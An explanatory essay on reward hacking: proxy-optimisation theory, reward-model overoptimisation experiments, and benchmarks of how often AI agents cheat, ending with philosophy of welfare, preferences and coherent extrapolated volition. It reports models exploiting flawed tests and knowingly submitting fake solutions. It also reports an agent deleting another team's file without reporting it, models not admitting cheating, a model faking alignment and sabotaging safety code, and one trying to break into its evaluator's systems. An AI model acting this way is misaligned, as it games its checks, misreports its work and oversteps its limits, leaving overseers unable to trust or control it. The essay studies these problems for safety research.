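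This suggests that if the angle between the proxy and the target is at most θ, the designer should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Before then, no step can lower any target within θ of the proxy. For an angle of 40° and a vector of length 1, the limit is 0.64, so the designer would stop at the turn just described. If the path had turned by only 45°, the proxy's gain would have been 0.71 and the target would still have risen slightly.

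Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. The target fell from its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that every non-constant proxy was hackable unless it ranked policies exactly as the target did. Hackability is therefore a poor predictor of whether optimisation will do harm, at least for randomly generated rewards like these.

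The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it stops when any one of the possible targets might fall, even if most would still rise. It also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, and a designer who underestimates the angle may do as badly as one with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a method that maximises the worst case over all targets within the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, training policies against a set of plausible proxies.

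The size of an error in the reward is hard to judge because small errors can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a little reward for something useful only as a means, such as money. In a case like the paper's, reaching the real goal earns 100 but is possible only once in 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. If the proxy also pays 5 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the goal. The extra reward is a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step.

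### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must convey about the target before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. To separate catastrophe from ordinary underperformance, they use two baselines:

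- Contemporary value is the best expected target value of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the target. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably just fall over and lie there.
- Primordial value is the best expected target value when an agent that knows its environment maximises a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

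Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s, which lies between these baselines. The amount of information is the mutual information between proxy and target, in bits. If the designer describes the target in a message of fixed length and someone builds the proxy from that message, the message must contain at least this many bits.

The theorem also depends on attainability, which is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let m be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the target value in that baseline. If a fully capable agent achieves an expected target value of at least s, then

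information ≥ (1/p) · [s · log₂(s/m) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − m))].

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is good, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer can't predict which. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. For the agent to get a good outcome half the time, the proxy must rank a good outcome first in about half of the groups. This takes at least 4 bits per group on average, or about 4 million bits in total. If the designer knew which group would be attainable, the minimum would be 4 bits.

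Optimising an imperfect proxy is dangerous when the agent is competent. A policy chosen without information can do little to change the world, which already suits people fairly well. A capable maximiser can reach the outcomes that its proxy ranks highest, and if the proxy contains little information about the target, those outcomes are hardly better than random ones. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get its code accepted, but a capable one could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, risking a catastrophic blackout.

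Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether the required information is out of reach. Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent might need terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Needing terabytes per outcome implies that acceptable outcomes are an extremely small fraction of all outcomes. That may be true if most conceivable streams of data are noise, but a designer could exclude noise with a short rule.

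The theorem does not allow for such rules, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem assumes that the agent can generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. They also assume that primordial value is far below contemporary value. The result gives conditions for catastrophe, but how closely real systems meet them is still an open question.

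The same researchers revised their baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They now compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but it does not come close to undoing the benefits of past human effort. They reject the best possible result as a baseline because an agent can fall well short of it and still do good. They also reject the worst possible result because only a malicious agent would produce it, and agents can do harm without malice, as people do to animals when they clear a rainforest.

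The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a less formal argument for the same worry. He holds that human value is fragile, meaning that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong utility function leaves almost nothing of worth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as a case of extremal Goodhart so severe that the outcome with the highest proxy score is no better for the target than a random one. He points out that the argument isn't airtight, because it doesn't establish when or why the correlation between proxy and target breaks down.

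Carlsmith also points out that the argument would apply to other people's values. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. These views have a lot in common, but taken to the extreme, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. If every small difference were fatal, an assistant that perfectly optimised Ana's utility would be about as bad for Ben as one with an arbitrary goal. He doubts that people's values are that far apart in practice. If he is right, some differences between an AI system's values and a person's may be tolerable too.

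### Weaker agents, judged actions and revised objectives

An agent that stops short of the maximum may avoid most of the harm. In the budget example, an assistant that reaches 95% of the highest possible proxy score produces a target value of 4.97, still above the starting value of 4.65. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey, there is some proxy that requires no more information than that, and some level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better than contemporary value.

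In the proof, the agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. The proxy combines a weak signal of the target with noise. A little optimisation pressure shifts the agent towards policies with higher proxy scores, which are slightly better on average, and a KL penalty prevents it from using any policy outside the original set. The result requires that some of these policies may turn out better than others. It doesn't specify how much pressure to apply, and the gain may be very small.

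Real training never maximises its objective perfectly, but this shortfall isn't a deliberate limit. Maier and colleagues attribute it to networks that can't represent the ideal solution, finite data, and training that ends before it finds the best available solution. Finite data changes the objective that the model learns, so it adds a new error to the proxy as well as limiting how fully the proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that reward hacking requires both an incomplete score and an optimiser able to exploit the error. It is unclear how the theory applies to AI systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything once in use, though it might behave as if it were.

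Another option is to judge the agent's actions instead of their results. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a system trained to imitate people's actions, for example. The drawback is that a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't easily score the individual steps towards a cure, but could reward an agent for achieving one. Skalse and colleagues' result still applies, because their reward functions can score actions as well as situations. An imperfect score for actions is hackable if the agent maximises it and its policies can vary freely.

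Revising the objective during use has stronger support. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for objectives fixed in advance, and they expect an agent to do better if it can ask questions and receive feedback as it works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' weaker sense.

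Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how a person could revise a proxy that can include only some attributes. At each step she includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the robot makes a small improvement before she chooses again. In the budget example she would start with clinics and parks and stop at 3 units each, where the target is highest. The robot must not waste resources, so it may reduce an omitted attribute only to increase one in the proxy. Without this condition, the only choice safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

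Another option is a robot that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in the target. In the example, this robot would keep visits at 7 and could not improve on the starting point. Combining the two methods works better in theory, because the process converges on the best possible state if the person always names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the rest alone.

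All of this requires the person to know the sensitivities. To stop at 3 units each, she has to notice that another unit spent on visits would now do as much good as one spent on clinics, even though she left visits out of the proxy because nobody could measure their benefit.

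## What has been measured when AI systems optimise proxies?

Experiments show that AI systems trained on flawed proxies exploit them, sometimes until performance on the target collapses. How often this happens varies enormously with the test and the developer, and it is still unclear whether the harm grows as systems become more capable. To observe overoptimisation, researchers must compare the proxy score with a separate measure of the target that is not used in training, and such a measure is usually hard to get.

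### A gold model in place of people

Asking people to judge a language model's answers at every stage of training would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs, then used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models were the proxies U, and the gold score was the target V.

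They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original model. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in gold score over the starting model is approximately

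best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α controls how steeply the gain rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 standard deviation of the gold score when the proxy is used to choose among about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when it is used to choose among about 22,000. For any α and β, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

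Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

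Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as very long ones, and the proxy scores them inaccurately. If they are right, collecting new comparisons as the model changes and retraining the proxy should help. Their formula predicts that splitting a run of length d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to the gain. At the original peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

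An experiment with a synthetic gold standard can't reveal errors in that standard. People who label answers sometimes prefer one that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In their own experiment, an answer that got a high gold score by only appearing good would have counted as a success. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share errors that human judges would not make.

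Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which fit a language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to ones in the dataset, and found that these win rates followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

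### How much a proxy improves with more data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proved one and also fitted it to experiments. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

Their theoretical model treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. The gain over a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards can then be at most

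σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments, the first of which concerns the limit on KL divergence. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution. A KL divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), and doubling that gain requires four times the divergence.

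The second argument is that M comparisons give information about at most 2M different answers, so choosing any other answer does no better than average. The best possible result is the highest-reward answer among the relevant ones compared, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. As in the optimizer's curse, the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

Aouad and colleagues prove that a proxy can come close to this limit by comparing every pair within a smaller set of answers. A thousand comparisons are enough to rank about 45 answers, and M comparisons rank about √(2M). Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M is large. Random labelling errors change the constant but not the form of the law.

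When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, or raising M to the fourth power. A developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Going from a thousand to a million would raise the gain by only about 41%. These figures take p as 1 and ignore constants. If only a tenth of the answers are relevant to each prompt, the developer would need about a billion comparisons, which is still impractical.

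The theorem also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimise, should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to it. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real user requests and had a language model write 600 answers to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score its chosen answers reached at any number of answers.

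For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve explained at least 94.7% of the variation in every setting, including those where random errors reversed about a third of the labels and those where the researchers reweighted the answers by proxy score instead of picking the top one.

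The evidence that growth is very slow is therefore strong, but the evidence for its exact form is weaker. A curve in log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the predicted curve, in the square root of log M, when the labels had errors. Under the log M curve, doubling the gain would require squaring the number of comparisons rather than raising it to the fourth power, so doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a million. The square-root curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

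The design limits the result in other ways. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the curve measures the value of more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer can't do. They used no human labels and did not train a language model against the proxies.

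The law also describes only the height of the peak. In the theoretical construction, the proxy equals the expected reward given the comparisons, much like the corrected estimates that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimising such a proxy does no harm on average. Real reward models lack this guarantee, which is why Gao and colleagues' curves turn down.

### Training models on a flawed score

Besides reward models, developers increasingly train AI systems on proxies that a program can check, such as whether code passes a set of tests. This removes errors in predicting people's judgements, but the tests may not cover everything the code should do.

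In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on about 3,200 programming problems. They rewarded it for the share of an incomplete set of tests that its program passed, and deliberately left three loopholes that allowed a program to pass without solving the problem. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeded. They calculated the gold score from a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

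The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, by which time about 65% of the solutions were hacks. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, but here the target is whether a program works rather than another model's score.

The model's written reasoning changed during training. In one sorting task, it solved the problem honestly at step 20. At step 40 it used the always-equal object and treated this as a proper solution. By step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. When Beigi and colleagues closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to the remaining ones. Rewarding the gold score suppressed the cheating, but the cheating returned quickly once they restored the flawed tests.

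A score can also fail without any deliberate loophole. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding case citations, legal jargon and length. They recorded whether each answer was correct but did not reward correctness. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The model had mostly stopped answering. Before training, 90.0% of its responses contained a properly formatted answer, and afterwards 10.9% did. The reward favoured responses longer than the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), and the model was supposed to put its answer at the end. As the responses grew to fill the limit, the answer was often missing. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid giving an answer or reached the limit before it could give one. It got 65.7% right on the roughly 35 questions it did answer,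 compared with 55.6% before training, but that sample is too small to show that training left its legal reasoning intact.

How bad this looks depends on what counts as the target, which researchers have to choose even in a controlled experiment. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The figures imply that this reward fell from about 0.10 to 0.03 per question. It started low because the model had been close to guessing, so its wrong answers cancelled most of its right ones. Someone who considers a wrong legal answer worse than none might think little was lost.

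Both studies show that exploitation happens and how it develops. They don't indicate how common it is, because the researchers chose scores they expected to fail.

### How often current models cheat

Tests of finished models count how often a model cheats when it has the chance, which is closer to that question but still different from it. The model is no longer learning during these tests, so its behaviour reflects earlier training on scores that outsiders usually can't see.

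The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

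The first, second, fourth and fifth rows below come from the tracker's page, and the rest come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
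| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest cheating rate matters if an agent has many opportunities to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to 0%, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability would be 98%. However, Gray Swan designs its scenarios to contain a temptation, and nobody knows how often ordinary work contains one.

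The rates also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, the next most honest model, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 cheats nearly three times as often on this test as on Gray Swan's. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that simply telling a model to do its own work can sometimes control the tendency to cheat.

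The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates because this monitor may miss cases.

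When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

These tests all show that cheating is widespread among current models, and the models that cheat more in one test often cheat more in others. The results can't be combined into a single rate, however. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing, advises against pooling such figures because each depends on its tasks, on whether the model can inspect the scoring code, and on what the testers count as an exploit.

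### Does the harm grow with capability?

The harm from cheating depends on how often it happens and how much damage each case does. Most of the evidence is about frequency, and it is mixed.

When researchers keep the training the same and vary the model, larger models sometimes exploit more. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, hacking appeared at 7 billion parameters, at a rate of 0.48, and rose to 0.65 at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues found no such effect. Their language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. But they compared only two sizes, and they considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do so. The coding model that knowingly submitted a false solution suggests that models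 now can.

Among finished models, AISI found no clear trend with capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. More capable models may still be better at exploiting scores, because developers train finished models differently and some put much more effort into preventing cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a DeepSeek model with an exploit rate of 0.6% and a closely related version, trained with additional reinforcement learning, with a rate of 13.9% on the same benchmark. If training alone can make that much difference, comparing models from different companies reveals little about the effect of capability.

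*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem will worsen as models become more capable. Any practical score compresses many human concerns into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score, and a stronger model is better at finding the bad ones that take little effort to produce. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but some of the strongest models have low rates of reward hacking, which shows that the tendency can be countered, at least on the tests in use. Anthropic said in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

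There is better evidence that minor cheating can lead to worse behaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of cheating that did little harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which would make it easier for cheating to carry over from one task to another.

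*Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which learning to cheat led to broader misbehaviour. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to pretend to be aligned and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. What a model learns from exploiting a proxy therefore seems to depend partly on how the training presents the exploit.

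AISI points out that the damage from cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. If the rate halved while the average damage rose tenfold, the expected harm would be five times as great. In one of its own tests, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

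Cheating also makes the question harder to study, because a model that cheats successfully can appear more capable than it is. AISI therefore reviews its records by hand. It says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

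## What would it mean to define good as what others want?

In the experiments, researchers picked the target themselves, such as a program that passes a complete set of tests. The assistant that works for Ana and Ben also needs a target, and the proposal is that it should aim to satisfy their utility functions. Even if it could read those functions perfectly, without effort and on a common scale, the proposal could be wrong, because getting what one wants may be only a rough guide to what is good. In that case, a perfect measure of utility would still be a proxy.

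### Wanting something and benefiting from it

A person's preferences cover everything she wants, all things considered, while her welfare is only what is good for her. The two usually overlap, because most people want health, friends and enough money. They differ when people care about something beyond their own lives. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want his sister to suffer, even if he would never hear about it. If she suffers, Bob doesn't get what he wants, but most people wouldn't say that his own life has gone worse.

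A person's preferences are a matter of psychology, but what is good for her depends on what she ought to want for her own sake, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go better. Objective-list theorists add other goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Preference theorists hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, though many of them count only her preferences about her own life. If they count all of her preferences, her welfare is the same thing as the satisfaction of her preferences.

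The economist John Harsanyi defended a preference theory for several decades. In his *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), the "principle of preference autonomy" makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good or bad for him. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives two reasons for this: it is wrong to make a competent adult live by someone else's values, and nobody can show that someone else's values are a better guide to his interests. Suppose Peter could become a good mathematician or historian, and chooses history. An observer may think Peter has misjudged his talent or his chances of a job. But if Peter doesn't care whether mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, Harsanyi sees no rational argument that he should have chosen it for that reason.

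*Individual preferences and social justice* calls this principle disturbing and argues that comparisons of welfare need a basis that doesn't depend on people's attitudes. It argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights assumes such a basis by including economic and social rights. The worry is clearest for people who have grown used to deprivation and no longer ask for much. Harsanyi could answer that they would want more if they knew what they were missing, which is often true but not guaranteed.

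### Help that people would not choose

Carlsmith presents the choice between welfare and preference as a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others impartially. Suppose a helper can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia he will never see. The cruise would do more for his welfare, but he wants the better chance of utopia and would be angry with a helper who sent the ticket for his sake.

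In his other case, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. A helper can give them five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. A hedonistic helper chooses five each, because the total is ten instead of nine. But Sally and Bob both wanted the other option and would still want it after careful reflection, so only the helper prefers the outcome.

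Objective-list theories and theories that count only self-regarding preferences also sometimes require a helper to do something that the person being helped would reject, even when that person is well informed and wants nothing harmful.

How serious this is depends partly on what makes things valuable. A moral realist believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks. If pleasure really is what is good for Sally and Bob, the hedonist is at least right about their welfare, but must still decide whether to override their wishes for their own good. A subjectivist believes that value depends on each agent's own attitudes, and so can't appeal to a fact about value that holds regardless of them. Carlsmith compares the subjectivist helper to Johnny Appleseed, the American famous for planting apple trees. In the comparison, Appleseed gives apple trees to farmers who would rather have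 cherry trees, only because he prefers apples.

Nearly every theory of welfare gives great weight to things people like, so help based on one of them is usually welcome, even if it isn't what people would have chosen. Most farmers, for example, would still be glad of an apple tree. This defence fails when someone would rather have no help. Carlsmith has met people who think that, side effects aside, they are morally obliged to trap him in a machine that would give him endless pleasure, even though he strongly objects. A hedonist can oppose this for other reasons, such as a right to refuse, but can't argue that the machine would be bad for Carlsmith.

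Harsanyi rejects hedonism because people want real success and real friends, not the illusion of them, and because parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want their children's happiness rather than their own. These examples show that people want more than pleasure, but a hedonist can accept that and still deny that getting the other things they want is good for them.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, replies that Harsanyi's own reasoning leads to happiness as the measure of good, because counting people's concern for others counts the same welfare several times. Suppose Sally's utility is her own pleasure S, and Bob's is 0.8S + 0.2B, where B is his pleasure. The sum is 1.8S + 0.2B, so a unit of pleasure counts nine times as much if Sally gets it. Nine units for Sally and none for Bob score 16.2, while five units each score only 10. Ng would count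 any happiness Bob feels at Sally's good fortune, but not his concern for her as such. This correction is sensible if the aim is to give everyone's welfare equal weight, but unnecessary if the aim is to do what Sally and Bob want, because Bob wants Sally's pleasure to have the extra weight.

### Help that serves every preference

The other side of the dilemma is to satisfy people's preferences whatever they are for. Critics doubt that this does people any good when the preference seems pointless. A man might want a distant box he will never see to contain an even number of tennis balls, or another might spend his time counting the blades of grass in his garden without enjoying it. Carlsmith is less troubled by such cases than most. When he imagines the first man hoping and weeping over the box, he would happily add a ball to make the number even, and he suspects that many of his own interests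 would look just as silly to an alien.

Carlsmith changes his mind when satisfying others' preferences requires larger sacrifices. He uses a standard example from AI safety, an AI system he calls Clippy, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose many Clippys exist in distant star systems and will never interact with people or learn what people do. If there are enough of them, building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences overall than saving lives or preventing suffering. Carlsmith concludes that he doesn't want to maximise the satisfaction of preferences.

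Sadists make the problem worse. Suppose a large number of them want somebody to suffer in a certain patch of desert, although none of them will ever find out whether anybody does. The usual defence is that the victim's preference is stronger, but if it is a thousand times as strong as each sadist's, 1,001 sadists outweigh it. A preference utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total satisfaction of preferences, could respond by refusing to count sadists, but Carlsmith asks what would justify this. If the distant agents instead wanted the desert covered in paperclips, and a single conservationist wanted it left as sand, a preference utilitarian would side with the majority. Both cases have many weak preferences on one side and a strong one on the other. They differ because suffering is bad, which a theory based only on preferences can't take into account.

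### Correcting and excluding preferences

Harsanyi avoids some of these results by counting only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A. An addict who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without a drug has an informed preference to stop, even if he keeps giving in to the urge. Harsanyi also accepts that an addict could decide, with equal care, that he is better off with the drug. He mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last and very painful illness because he wanted to think clearly.

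These corrections impose little on anyone, since Ron would thank a helper who gave him A. But they depend on the helper's judgement. Harsanyi points out that nobody has direct access to the correct information, so the helper has to work out Ron's informed preferences from the best information they have. If the helper is wrong about the medicine, the supposed correction replaces Ron's mistake with the helper's.

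Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day. He puts the man who counts blades of grass in this group, and reasons that the more pointless a behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. But whether a behaviour seems pointless depends on the observer, so this rule brings in much more of the helper's own outlook and would let him discount a wish because he can't understand it.

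Better information may not change a sadist's mind, so Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argues that a person who bears ill will towards others still belongs to the moral community, but that the ill will has no claim on it. Most people agree, but this is a moral judgement about which wants deserve to count, and it doesn't come from the sadist's own wants.

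In his 1992 paper he goes further and excludes all "external" preferences from social utility, including those about the distant future or remote parts of the universe. This rules out the preferences of both the faraway sadists and the paperclip maximisers. But it also rules out Carlsmith's wish for a utopia he will never see, so the helper would send him the cruise ticket after all.

A filter is easiest to defend when the person whose preference it changes would agree to the change. Ron would agree at once, the grass-counter might not, and a sadist who knows all the facts and endorses his own cruelty would not.

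### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious version of idealised preferences as the goal of a first superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity as a whole, the AI would estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where the resulting wishes agree. The third condition is meant to handle cases that information alone can't settle. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes he is protecting others, and he wants to become someone who doesn't hate. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky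 doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Extrapolation becomes less trustworthy the further it goes, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which this happens:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.
- Spread is how far the result varies with chance or with decisions she has not yet made.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.

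The AI should be more reluctant to act on a wish with greater distance, spread or muddle, but less so when the wish is to prevent something. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it, so a firm, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes don't agree enough to give an answer, the AI should stop instead of guessing. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

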